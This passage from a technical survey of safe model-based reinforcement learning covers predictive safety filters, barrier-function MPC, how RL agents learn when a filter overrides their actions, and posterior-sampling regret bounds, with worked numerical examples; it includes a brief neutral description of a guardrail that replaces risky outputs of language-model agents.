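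Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that a safety filter is easier to find than a good policy, because the filter only has to keep the system safe. It doesn't depend on the task, and it could also supervise a human, such as a student driver.

### What the guarantee needs

With an imperfect model, the real state drifts off the plan. At step $k$ of the plan the filter therefore shrinks every limit by the fraction

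$$\varepsilon_k=\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,k}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the margin and $\rho<1$ describes how quickly feedback could bring the system back to a planned path. The filter never computes that feedback rule. It appears only in the proof, so it is enough that one exists.

Sometimes the filter finds no $N$-step plan, because the backup controller in this scheme must keep the system within its limits but may let it leave the terminal safe set. A plan at one step therefore does not guarantee an equally long plan at the next. When this happens, the filter looks for a plan one step shorter, which the rest of the last successful plan can supply, and it shortens the horizon again after each further failure. If the horizon runs out, the system is in the terminal safe set and the backup controller takes over. SafeMPC has a similar fallback, but it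 replays its stored plan instead of planning again from the measured state.

The theorem states that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is an error size $\hat e>0$ with the following property. If the model errors allowed by $\bar{\mathcal E}$ are no larger than $\hat e$, and the filter finds a plan at the start, then the system satisfies all its constraints at all times with probability at least $p_{\mathcal S}$, whatever the agent proposes. The dynamics are deterministic, so this probability concerns only whether the confidence sets contain the true model error.

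The theorem does not give a value for $\hat e$, so Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest simulating the filtered system with many models drawn from the posterior and lowering $\hat e$ until every simulation stays within the tightened limits. In practice, the probability is therefore only as reliable as this test.

They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing upright, to 180 degrees, without passing 185 degrees on one side or 60 on the other. The initial data covered only the region around the bottom. The model was a Bayesian linear regression on nine polynomial features, updated after each episode of 70 steps. The terminal safe set was a small region around the bottom, with the motor off. The pendulum could therefore climb only as far as the filter could plan a return to that region within 20 steps. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds of experience, the pendulum reached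 the top without violating a constraint. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning policy violated the constraints.

The margins in this test were large. With the chosen $\rho=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the limits shrink by 38% at the twentieth step, and by the fifty-eighth no admissible state would remain. This restricts the filter to tasks where the system can return to safety quickly.

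The guarantee also depends on its assumptions. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that minor deviations from the model assumptions can make the filter fail and put the system at risk. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which drives the system back towards the states where the original filter works. The extended filter can recover from an unexpected disturbance, although it can't undo a violation that has already happened.

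### Filters with neural-network models

Bayesian regression and GPs suit small systems. For larger ones, model-based RL usually trains an ensemble of neural networks on the same data, each of which predicts a mean and a noise variance for the next state. Where the predicted means differ, the data are not enough to determine the mean, so the spread of the predictions serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

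Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, built a filter on such an ensemble. For a state with one component, their measure of certainty is

$$G=\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{noise variance}+\text{variance of the networks' means}} .$$

$G$ is close to 1 when the networks agree and close to 0 when they disagree strongly. The filter may plan only through states and actions where $G$, averaged over the components of the state, exceeds a threshold. Without this condition, the optimiser can find a plan that looks safe only because the model is wrong, which they think happened in an earlier ensemble filter.

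Frauenknecht and colleagues' proof that the predicted tube contains the real state assumes that the model has negligible bias wherever $G$ is high. This is a strong assumption, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In a cart-pole test with the necessary constants known, all 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the tube. For the learning experiments, however, the researchers simplified the tube and left out the feedback, which they acknowledge breaks the formal guarantee.

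These experiments covered a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone with twelve state variables, with eight runs of each. The filtered agent earned about as much reward as unfiltered agents and violated the constraints less often than with the earlier filter, especially on the cart-pole and the drone. Solving the planning problem took too long for use on real hardware, so the drone result is evidence that the certainty condition helps in larger systems, but not yet that such a filter could control a real drone.

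### What the agent learns behind a filter

Whenever the filter intervenes, the system receives a different action from the one the agent proposed. The learning algorithm has to attribute the resulting reward to one of the two actions.

Wabersich and Zeilinger attribute the outcome of a filtered action to the action the agent proposed. The filter is then part of the environment from the agent's perspective, so any RL algorithm can run without modification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) contrasts this arrangement, which safeguards the environment, with safeguarding the policy, where the algorithm treats the agent and filter together as the policy it is training.

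Treating the filter as part of the environment has two drawbacks. When the cart is at 4 metres, every proposal between −1 and +2 results in the same braking, so the agent cannot learn from experience which of them is better. This is known as action aliasing. The same proposal in the same observed state can also have different consequences, because the filter changes whenever the model is updated and its fallback depends on how long ago it last found a full plan, which the agent does not observe.

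Attributing the reward to the applied action gives the agent correct data about the system, but the filter can then make its policy worse than necessary. Suppose a room needs 2 units of heat. Heaters A and B supply $a$ and $b$ units at a cost of

$$(a+b-2)^2+0.1\,b^2 ,$$

where the last term makes B slightly expensive. The agent proposes $a=2$, $b=0$, which would cost nothing. If A may safely supply only 1 unit, the closest safe action is $a=1$, $b=0$, at a cost of 1. The best safe action also turns on heater B, at about 0.91 units, and costs only 0.09. The filter misses it because it measures distance between actions and ignores their cost.

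*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) analyses this problem for Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the long-run cost $Q(x,u)$ of each action and picks the action with the lowest estimate. Even with perfect estimates throughout the safe set, moving the agent's choice to the nearest safe action does not in general give the best safe policy. The agent has no data from outside the safe set, so it may prefer an unsafe action for no good reason. The paper proposes minimising $Q$ over safe actions only, and applying the same restriction when updating the estimates.

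Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that lowers cost, and the filter can reverse that direction. Suppose the heating policy has one parameter $\theta$ and proposes $a=\theta$, $b=2-\theta$. At $\theta=1.5$, the filter applies $a=1$, $b=0.5$. A gradient that ignores the filter is −0.1, so the policy update raises $\theta$ to shift load to the cheaper heater. But heater A is already at its limit, so raising $\theta$ only turns heater B down, and the true gradient is +0.9. Following the wrong gradient leads to $\theta=2$ and a cost of 1, while following the true gradient leads to $\theta\approx1.09$ and a cost of 0.09.

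Gros and colleagues derive the correction for deterministic policies. If $\pi_\theta$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_\theta^{\perp}$ the filtered one, then

$$\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta^{\perp}=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta\,M,\qquad M=Z\,(Z^\top H Z)^{-1}Z^\top .$$

The columns of $Z$ span the directions in which the action can still move along the active constraints, and $H$ accounts for the curvature of those constraints. With linear constraints, $M$ reduces to $ZZ^\top$, which deletes the blocked directions. In the heating example, this deletes the change in $a$ and keeps the change in $b$. The correction removes the bias but not the aliasing, because $M$ is zero when the constraints block every direction, and the agent then learns nothing from that state.

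If costs are attributed to the actions the agent proposes, it does not need this correction, because its cost estimates already include the filter's effect. But it has to learn that effect from experience. How much either arrangement loses depends on the problem. In the cart-pole demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, the filtered agent learned faster than the unfiltered one.

### The planner as the policy

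A filter adds a planner to a policy that was trained without one. *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) instead uses the MPC problem as the policy. The stage cost, terminal cost, model and constraints can depend on a parameter vector $\theta$, which RL tunes from the costs observed on the real system.

The same optimisation problem supplies everything a Q-learning algorithm needs. Its optimal value from state $x$ is the estimate $V_\theta(x)$ of the cost still to come. Solving it again with the first action fixed to $u$ gives $Q_\theta(x,u)$, and the first action of the unrestricted solution is the policy. After a step with cost $\ell$ that ends in state $x'$, the algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

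$$\big(\ell(x,u)+V_\theta(x')-Q_\theta(x,u)\big)^2 .$$

For this it needs the derivative of the solution with respect to $\theta$. An optimal plan satisfies a system of equations $R(z,\theta)=0$, where $z$ contains the plan together with the multipliers that price each constraint. Differentiating these equations gives

$$\frac{dz}{d\theta}=-\Big(\frac{\partial R}{\partial z}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta} .$$

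The computer therefore solves the planning problem once and then solves a linear system, without retracing the solver's iterations. The formula holds where the active constraints are independent and the optimum is strict. Policy-gradient methods need this linear system because they use the derivative of the plan. Q-learning doesn't need it, because the derivative of the optimal value follows directly from the solution and its multipliers.

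Gros and Zanon prove that a suitably tuned scheme can deliver the optimal policy of the real system even with a wrong model, including when the real system is random. A short calculation shows why this is possible. Let $V^\star(x)$ be the lowest expected cost achievable from $x$ on the real system, and $Q^\star(x,u)$ the cost of taking $u$ first and acting optimally afterwards. Take any model $\hat f$, use $V^\star$ as the terminal cost, and choose the stage cost

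$$\hat\ell(x,u)=Q^\star(x,u)-V^\star(\hat f(x,u)) .$$

A one-step plan then minimises $\hat\ell(x,u)+V^\star(\hat f(x,u))=Q^\star(x,u)$, so it picks the optimal action even when the model's prediction is wrong. The minimum is again $V^\star(x)$, so the argument extends to longer horizons as long as $V^\star$ is finite at the states the model predicts. Because $Q^\star$ is not known in advance, RL has to approach it by trial and error, and can do so only if the parameterisation is flexible enough.

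With less freedom, the best model for control may differ from the most accurate one. Suppose a command $u$ moves a cart $\theta u$ metres towards a limit at 10 metres, and the true factor is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The penalty is 1 for each metre short of the limit and 10 for each metre past it. The planner uses a single value of $\theta$ and commands $u=10/\theta$. With the most accurate value, $\theta=1$, the cart ends at 9 or 11 metres, and the average penalty is 5.5. With $\theta=1.1$, it ends at about 8.2 or exactly 10 metres, and the average penalty falls to 0.9, although the model's squared error doubles. Regression would choose $\theta=1$, but RL raises it to 1.1 because increasing $\theta$ shortens the command (the derivative is −10 at $\theta=1$), which lowers the average penalty.

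### Keeping the updates safe

The same mechanism can make the controller more dangerous. If the penalty is only 0.5 per metre past the limit, RL lowers $\theta$ to 0.9, and the cart ends at 12.2 metres half the time. Every plan still stays within the limit according to the planner's model, but RL has changed that model.

Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, prevent this by restricting the updates. Their planner is robust, with a tube like the one in the previous section. For each state and action it uses a set $\hat{\mathcal S}_+(x,u,\theta)$ that should contain every possible next state. RL may change the shape of this set to improve performance, but only subject to

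$$x_{t+1}\in\hat{\mathcal S}_+(x_t,u_t,\theta)\quad\text{for every recorded step } t .$$

For the cart, this would mean planning with a range of factors instead of a single value. Once the agent has observed 0.9 and 1.1, every update must keep both in the range, even if a narrower range would bring more reward. The algorithm does not make updates that would violate the condition. It chooses exploratory actions by solving a variant of the planning problem, so exploration also respects the constraints.

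Before the agent has seen the factor 1.1, though, it could narrow the range to exclude that factor, and the next command might overrun. Zanon and Gros call this a fundamental limitation, because without further assumptions about the system, no finite data set can guarantee that a set smaller than the whole state space contains all future states. They therefore speak of $\eta$-safety, where $\eta$ is the probability, given the data, that the set is large enough, and they note that $\eta$ is generally difficult to compute. A GP with a known bound on its norm provides the kind of assumption needed, but the bound must be justified.

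To keep the computation manageable, they use a linear model and treat everything nonlinear as a disturbance. This also greatly reduces the number of past transitions the algorithm has to store and check. For a strongly nonlinear system, the disturbance set becomes large and the controller becomes cautious. They tested the method on two simulated examples.

### Barrier functions inside the planner

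So far safety beyond the next step has relied on a horizon long enough to reach a terminal safe set, and long horizons are slow to compute. A control barrier function (CBF) can take over part of that work. It is a function $h$ that is at least zero at safe states, and it must satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\lambda)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1 .$$

Each step may then use up at most a fraction $\lambda$ of the remaining margin, so $h$ never becomes negative. There has to be an admissible action that achieves this from every safe state, which makes the choice of $h$ difficult. For the cart, the distance to the limit is not enough, because a fast cart may be unable to stop within it. Subtracting the braking distance gives

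$$h=10-x-\tfrac14v^2 ,$$

with position $x$ and speed $v$. One second of full braking leaves this $h$ exactly unchanged, so a suitable action always exists. At position 0 with a speed of 4, $\lambda=1$ permits an acceleration of up to 0.74, while $\lambda=0.5$ requires braking at 0.42 or more. A controller that looks only one step ahead now keeps the cart able to stop, unlike the one-step controller with a plain position limit.

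Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2025), in *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning*, put this condition into a trainable MPC controller. They assume known dynamics with random disturbances and require the condition to hold for each of $M$ sampled disturbances. Q-learning adjusts $\lambda$ and a small neural network that serves as the terminal cost. Any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 keeps the barrier valid, so tuning $\lambda$ for performance cannot remove the protection.

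The test system was linear, with two state variables that had to stay between −3 and 3. After 1,000 training episodes, the controller with a one-step horizon performed about as well as a fixed MPC controller with a twelve-step horizon and needed almost a hundred times less computation. Its constraint violation rate was 0.084%, compared with 0.1% for the twelve-step controller. The rate during training was 0.094%, so learning added little risk.

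The low violation rates are an experimental result for one small system, and the theory guarantees much less. Airaldi and colleagues prove that enough samples make the condition hold with any desired probability, provided the planning problem always has a solution. In their experiment, they used 32 samples and softened the constraints so that a solution always existed. With 32 samples, their bound for convex problems certifies at 95% confidence only that the condition fails with a probability below about 14% at each step. Certifying 0.1% would take about 4,700 samples.

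*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) drops the assumption that the dynamics and the safe set are known. Its agent, PECTS, learns the dynamics with an ensemble and the barrier function $h$ with another neural network, which is trained on nearby states that a sensor labels as safe or unsafe. PECTS limits how steep the barrier network can be so that the planner can check the barrier condition for an uncertain next state, by evaluating $h$ at the predicted mean and subtracting the steepness limit times the predicted spread. The planner samples many action sequences and replaces the beginnings of unsafe ones with safe beginnings from other sequences. After five failed searches, it ignores the task and looks for the actions that best restore the safety margin.

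Kaypak and colleagues simulated three kinds of robot on two tasks, following a circle between walls and reaching a goal among obstacles. They compared PECTS with an MPC agent that used a learned safety classifier, and with three model-free methods for CMDPs. The model-free agents trained for 5,000 episodes and the others for 500. The table gives the range of safe episodes across all six combinations of robot and task, and the success rate in the hardest combination, a car-like robot reaching a goal.

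| Method | Safe episodes | Goals reached, car-like robot |
|---|---|---|
| PECTS | 100% in all six | 98.0% |
| MPC with safety classifier | 89.5–100% | 77.4% |
| PPO-Lag | 84.8–100% | 3.4% |
| CPO | 94.7–100% | 0.3% |
| CUP | 76.6–91% | 4.5% |

These figures come from testing the trained policies without further learning. They are not evidence that the agent learned without collisions, because early in training the planner often failed to find a safe plan and had to switch to recovery. On the circle task, some of the other methods earned more reward while staying safe.

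The theoretical bounds are again much weaker than the results. In an example run with the car-like robot, an existing bound on the probability of leaving the safe set stayed close to 1 throughout. A new bound by Kaypak and colleagues came close to 0 when it covered the next 25 steps, but rose near the walls when it covered 40 or 50. Twenty-five steps take half a second, while an episode on the circle lasts 20 seconds. They calculated these bounds from the true noise distribution, which the agent doesn't know.

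*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists feasibility and deadlock among the open problems for filters with hard barrier constraints. In a deadlock, the constraints allow only actions that make no progress. For example, a robot may stop in front of an obstacle because every step around it would reduce the safety margin too fast. The review describes high-dimensional and partially observable systems as the main obstacle to wider use.

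### A filter for language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, describes a guardrail for language-model agents. An agent that shops online has no position or speed to constrain, so the state is instead the model's latent representation, the internal numbers that encode its situation. The agent's outputs are the actions, and the constraint is to stay out of situations that lead to a catastrophe such as a collision or bankruptcy. The guardrail monitors each output and replaces a risky one with a safe one. Most existing guardrails classify the output and make the agent refuse, but refusing does not help when a car needs to brake. In simulated driving and e-commerce, the new guardrail steered agents away from catastrophes while preserving task performance. It is trained with RL for safety and can be wrapped around different models, but training alone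 does not provide the bound on model error or the known terminal safe set that the predictive safety filter's theorem requires.

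## Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning

Filters and robust planners limit which actions a learning agent may take, but the agent still has to choose among those they allow. If it always plans with its best current estimate of the model, it can settle on a poor policy and never discover its mistake, even if it updates that estimate as data arrive.

### How the best estimate misleads

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem using an agent that repeatedly chooses among three actions. Each action either succeeds or fails, with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the agent starts by estimating every rate at 0.5. If it tries the third action first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that action rises to 0.75, so it chooses the action again. Further trials bring the estimate towards 0.7, which is still above the 0.5 estimated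 for the other two actions, so the agent may never try them.

Occasional random actions would help, but they waste trials. In a second example, the agent has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third only five times, with two successes. The second action is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third might be better. An agent that explores at random tries the second and third equally often. Thompson sampling instead draws one plausible success rate for each action from the agent's posterior and picks the action with the highest draw. It picks the first action about 82% of the time, the third about 18%, and the second almost never. These are also the probabilities, given the data, that each action is the best.

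Random actions work even worse when the agent has to take many steps before it learns anything. RiverSwim, a standard test problem, has six states in a row. The agent starts at the left end, where it can earn a small reward, and it can earn a much larger one at the right end. Swimming left always works, but swimming right is against the current and often fails. An agent that mostly swims left and occasionally acts at random rarely reaches the right end.

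### The algorithm

Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, worked out how small samples of different treatments can help in planning further research. The problem came from clinical trials, where researchers must decide how many patients should get each treatment while they are still unsure which is better. Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, carried the method over to RL by sampling a model of the whole environment. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, named the algorithm PSRL and proved a regret bound for it. Before each episode, the agent

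1. updates its posterior over models with all the data so far;
2. draws one model from the posterior;
3. computes the optimal policy for that model.

It then follows this policy until the episode ends.

The agent samples the model's parameters, not the outcome of an action, so the sampled policies vary only as far as the agent is unsure about the model. Noise in the system increases this variation only by slowing down learning.

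Take the system

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\theta u_t+w_t ,$$

where the noise has standard deviation 0.2 and the prior for $\theta$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Each episode starts at 0 and lasts one step. The agent wants to land on 1, and its cost is the squared distance from 1. Actions can be at most 2 in size. If the sampled value $\theta_e$ is at least 0.5, the optimal action for it is $1/\theta_e$. Suppose the true $\theta$ is 0.8, so that the best action is 1.25.

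One observation at $u=1$ raises the precision of the estimate (the inverse of its variance) from $1/0.5^2=4$ to $4+1/0.2^2=29$, so the standard deviation of $\theta$ drops from 0.5 to about 0.19. The table shows four episodes with made-up draws. Its last column gives the amount by which the chosen action's expected cost exceeds that of the best action.

| Episode | Sampled $\theta_e$ | Action | Next state | New mean | New standard deviation | Extra cost |
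|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.45 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

The agent performed worst in the second episode, but its large action also made the effect of $\theta$ easier to distinguish from the noise. Before the first episode, 95% of samples of $\theta$ lay between about 0 and 2, which gave actions from 0.5 to the maximum of 2. After the fourth, 95% lay between 0.64 and 0.94, which gave actions from 1.06 to 1.56. The agent explores less as it learns, without a preset exploration schedule.

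### From regret to prediction errors

As in the definition of Bayesian regret, let $V^{\theta}_{\tilde\theta}(x)$ be the expected cost of an episode when the true parameters are $\theta$ and the agent plans with $\tilde\theta$. Here the agent always follows the optimal policy for the model it plans with. The regret of episode $e$ is $V^{\theta}_{\theta_e}(x)-V^{\theta}_{\theta}(x)$. The second term is hard to handle because it depends on the optimal policy for the true system, which the agent doesn't know.

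Osband and colleagues get rid of it with a simple observation. Given the data $\mathcal D_e$, the agent's beliefs about the true $\theta$ are described by the posterior, and $\theta_e$ is a draw from that same posterior. So for any function $g$ that the data determine,

$$\mathbb E[g(\theta)\mid\mathcal D_e]=\mathbb E[g(\theta_e)\mid\mathcal D_e].$$

Taking $g(\theta)=V^{\theta}_{\theta}(x)$ shows that the optimal cost in the true system and the optimal cost in the sampled model are equal on average. One can therefore replace the first by the second:

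$$\mathbb E\big[V^{\theta}_{\theta_e}(x)-V^{\theta}_{\theta}(x)\big]=\mathbb E\big[V^{\theta}_{\theta_e}(x)-V^{\theta_e}_{\theta_e}(x)\big].$$

The right-hand side compares the cost of the same policy in two systems. The agent can compute the cost in the sampled model, and it incurs the cost in the true system. There is no regret on average if the two costs agree, and if they differ, the episode produces data inconsistent with the sampled model.

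In a single episode, the sampled optimal cost can be far from the true one. Suppose the system's optimal cost is equally likely to be 10 or 20. Both the true and the sampled optimal costs average 15, but half the time they differ by 10. In the worked example they always agree, because the optimal cost is 0.04 (the variance of the noise) for every $\theta$ of at least 0.5.

The next step splits the gap into errors made at single steps. Let $J_k(x)$ be the expected cost of the sampled policy from step $k$ to the end of the episode in the true system, and $\tilde J_k(x)$ the same cost in the sampled model. Write $f$ and $\tilde f$ for the two systems' dynamics, and assume that the stage cost $\ell$ is known. With $u$ the policy's action in state $x$, the Bellman recursion breaks each cost into the present step and the rest:

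$$
\begin{aligned}
J_k(x)&=\ell(x,u)+\mathbb E\,J_{k+1}(f(x,u)+w),\\
\tilde J_k(x)&=\ell(x,u)+\mathbb E\,\tilde J_{k+1}(\tilde f(x,u)+w).
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtract the second line from the first, then add and subtract $\mathbb E\,\tilde J_{k+1}(f(x,u)+w)$. The stage costs cancel, leaving

$$
\begin{aligned}
J_k(x)-\tilde J_k(x)={}&\mathbb E\big[\tilde J_{k+1}(f(x,u)+w)-\tilde J_{k+1}(\tilde f(x,u)+w)\big]\\
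&+\mathbb E\big[J_{k+1}(x_{k+1})-\tilde J_{k+1}(x_{k+1})\big],
\end{aligned}
$$

where $x_{k+1}=f(x,u)+w$ is the state that the true system reaches. The first term is the effect of predicting one step with the wrong model. The second is the original gap, one step later, so the same calculation applies to it again. At the end of the episode no cost remains and the gap is zero. The whole gap is therefore the sum of the one-step terms along the true system's path. If the model is wrong about states the agent never visits, that adds nothing to the sum, and where the agent does visit, it collects the data to correct the model.

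Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, add an assumption that turns these cost differences into ordinary prediction errors. If moving the predicted next state by one unit changes the expected future cost by at most $L$, then

$$\mathbb E[\text{regret of episode } e]\le L\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k\big\|f(x_k,u_k)-\tilde f(x_k,u_k)\big\|\Big].$$

Noise helps because it smooths sudden jumps in cost, but $L$ can still be large near a hazard. If crossing a limit costs 100 and the noise has standard deviation 0.2, the expected cost rises by up to about 200 per unit of distance at the limit, which makes the bound weak.

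### The finite-state bound

With finitely many states, the model is a table that lists the probability of each next state for every combination of the $S$ states and $A$ actions. After $n$ visits to one state-action pair, the total error in its estimated probabilities is, with high probability, at most roughly $\sqrt{S/n}$. By the equal-distribution argument, the sampled model is just as likely as the true model to lie within that distance of the estimate.

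Over $T$ steps spread evenly across the $SA$ pairs, the sum of $1/\sqrt n$ over all visits comes to about $2\sqrt{SAT}$, and an uneven spread gives less. A wrong prediction can cost at most the reward of a whole episode, which is $\tau$ if the episode has $\tau$ steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying by $\sqrt S$ and $\tau$ gives the bound of Osband and colleagues:

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Regret}(T)]=O\big(\tau S\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}\big).$$

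"(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling" tested PSRL on RiverSwim with episodes of 20 steps. PSRL's total regret over 10,000 steps averaged 69, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2, an algorithm with similar theoretical bounds. The bound proved for PSRL is much looser than this result. With the constant from the proof, it is about 318,000, but an agent earning at most 1 per step cannot lose more than 10,000 over 10,000 steps. The bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 16 million steps.

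*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) lowers the earlier bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$ for every possible prior, without changing the algorithm. This rate is the best possible, up to logarithms, for systems whose rules may differ from one step of the episode to the next. The bound also has a second term that grows with the number of episodes only through logarithmic factors. Ignoring logarithms, this term is the larger of the two for about the first 8,600 episodes in a problem the size of RiverSwim.

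### Kolmogorov and eluder dimensions

Counting states is hopeless for most control problems. Six state variables, each cut into ten intervals, already give a million states. But a linear model with six state variables and two inputs has only 48 unknown coefficients. The 2014 bound by Osband and Van Roy depends on the complexity of the model class instead. With known rewards and noise of scale $\sigma$, it is

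$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Regret}(T)]=\tilde O\big(\mathbb E[L]\,\sigma\sqrt{d_K\,d_E\,T}\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides logarithms, $d_K$ is the Kolmogorov dimension and $d_E$ the eluder dimension.

The Kolmogorov dimension measures how quickly the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class grows as the approximation gets finer. With one unknown coefficient, an approximation ten times finer takes ten times as many functions, so the dimension is 1. With two coefficients, it takes a hundred times as many, so the dimension is 2. For smooth models, the dimension is usually the number of free parameters.

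The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs at which a function's value at each new input is still uncertain even though the earlier values are approximately known. If $f(u)=\theta u$, one exact observation at any nonzero $u$ determines the whole function. A table of unrelated entries remains uncertain until the last entry is observed, so its eluder dimension can equal the number of entries. For a linear model with $n$ outputs and $p$ features, both dimensions are about $np$, and the regret grows like $np\sqrt T$.

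A function class can be simple to describe but hard to explore. Suppose a function is zero at all but one of 1,000 inputs and the agent doesn't know which, as when a single hazard lies at an unknown location. The class is finite, with only 1,000 candidate functions, so its Kolmogorov dimension is zero. But the agent may have to check nearly every input, and the eluder dimension is close to 1,000.

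The analysis assumes that the agent can draw exact samples from the posterior and find the optimal policy for a known model, and that the system restarts after each episode. Osband and Van Roy list all three assumptions as shortcomings. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) extends the regret analysis to Gaussian process models.

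### Posterior sampling and optimism

Most earlier algorithms with regret guarantees, including UCRL2, explore through optimism. Before each episode, an optimistic agent builds a confidence set of models that fit the data. It then searches for the policy and the model in this set that together give the highest expected reward. The policy is optimal if it achieves this expected reward in the true environment, and otherwise the agent learns that the model was wrong. A PSRL agent instead samples one model from its posterior and solves only that model.

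The optimistic search is harder because it runs over both policies and models. For some simple problems in which the state never changes, it is NP-hard when the confidence set is an ellipsoid, the shape that usually fits the data best. Practical optimistic algorithms therefore often bound each unknown quantity separately, which allows them all to take their most favourable values at once. Suppose a plan's value is the average of 100 independent rewards, each estimated with a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising every estimate by two standard deviations raises the average by 0.2, but the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. A posterior sample puts some rewards too high and others too low, so most of the errors cancel.

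Russo and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated recommendation problem, where an agent picks 100 of 1,000 items to show. Thompson sampling had a cumulative regret of about 72. A standard optimistic algorithm had a regret of 1,223, which fell to 115 when they tuned its degree of optimism for this problem. With fewer items, the tuned version sometimes matched or beat Thompson sampling.

Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, show that PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice the regret bound of any optimistic algorithm whose proof follows the standard pattern. The confidence set appears only in the proof, so PSRL benefits from a tight set even if searching that set is infeasible. The theorem doesn't cover every optimistic algorithm. Goo and Hong point out that UCBVI, which has the best possible worst-case rate,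 doesn't fit a single model to its optimistic estimates, so they had to prove PSRL's rate separately.

### What the guarantee owes to the prior

Optimistic algorithms usually have a bound that holds for every system in a class, which is stronger than PSRL's bound on the average over the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that later variants of PSRL add optimism to obtain such worst-case bounds.

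The Bayesian bound is still somewhat useful if the prior is imperfect. Osband and colleagues show that if the prior gives a family of systems probability $p$, the expected regret within that family is at most the Bayesian bound divided by $p$. If $p$ is 1%, this limit is a hundred times the Bayesian bound, but it still grows more slowly than $T$. The argument fails if $p$ is zero.

A prior can also be so narrow that learning takes very long. Suppose the true $\theta$ in the worked example is 0.5, and ten observations at $u=1$ average 0.5. With the original prior standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate drops to 0.51. With a prior standard deviation of 0.05, it drops only to 0.81, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.04. The true value is then almost eight posterior standard deviations from the estimate, so PSRL would hardly ever sample a model near it.

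### Why one sample lasts a whole episode

Strens argued for keeping the same sample for several steps because the agent then tests one hypothesis coherently. For example, a corridor might have ten steps, with a small known reward at the start and an unknown reward at the far end that is large in half the models in the posterior. An agent that draws one model per episode walks all the way in half of its episodes. If it draws a new model at every step, it keeps turning back and reaches the end in ten steps only once in 1,024 episodes on average.

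Without natural episodes, the agent needs another rule for when to draw a new model. Strens suggested a fixed interval related to how far ahead the agent has to plan. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) suggests natural periods, such as a day of operation for a power plant. The agent in *Bayesian Optimal Control of Smoothly Parameterized Systems* (Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari, 2014) draws a new model only when a measure of its accumulated information has doubled, so draws become rarer as learning slows. This also saves computation, since the agent must compute a new policy after each draw.

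### Nothing keeps the agent safe

A sampled model fits the data, but it can misjudge which actions are safe where the data leave the dynamics uncertain. Suppose the state in the worked example must stay below 1.5. If the first sample is $\theta_e=0.5$, the agent applies $u=2$ and expects the state to land on 1. If the true $\theta$ is 1.5, the state lands near 3. Averaged over systems drawn from the prior, PSRL has about a 26% chance of breaking the limit in its first episode. An agent that planned with the prior mean would apply $u=1$ and have about an 18% chance. The risk is higher with sampling because a low sample leads to a large action.

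Adding the limit to the planning problem would barely help. In the sampled model the next state is close to 1, and the limit is two and a half standard deviations of noise away, so the planner would calculate a low risk of crossing it. The regret bound doesn't rule out violations either, because a bound that grows like $\sqrt T$ allows the number of crashes to grow indefinitely, even if every crash counts as a cost.

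Russo and colleagues describe a more cautious version of Thompson sampling that allows only actions whose expected reward under the posterior is above a set level. Actions excluded at first can become available later if experience with similar actions raises their expected reward. However, the restriction applies only to an average, like the budget in a CMDP.

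## Bayesian MPC, which plans with one sampled model per episode

PSRL needs the optimal policy for each model it samples. Computing that policy is usually infeasible for a system with continuous states, noise and constraints, even when the model is known exactly. Wabersich and Zeilinger replace it with an ordinary soft-constrained MPC controller. Their scheme, Bayesian MPC, draws one model from the posterior, plans with it for a whole episode, and then updates the posterior with the new data.

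### The algorithm

The designer supplies a dynamics model $f(x,u;\theta)$ and a cost $\ell(x,u;\theta)$, together with a prior for the unknown parameters $\theta$. Each episode lasts $\tau$ steps. In episode $e$, the controller

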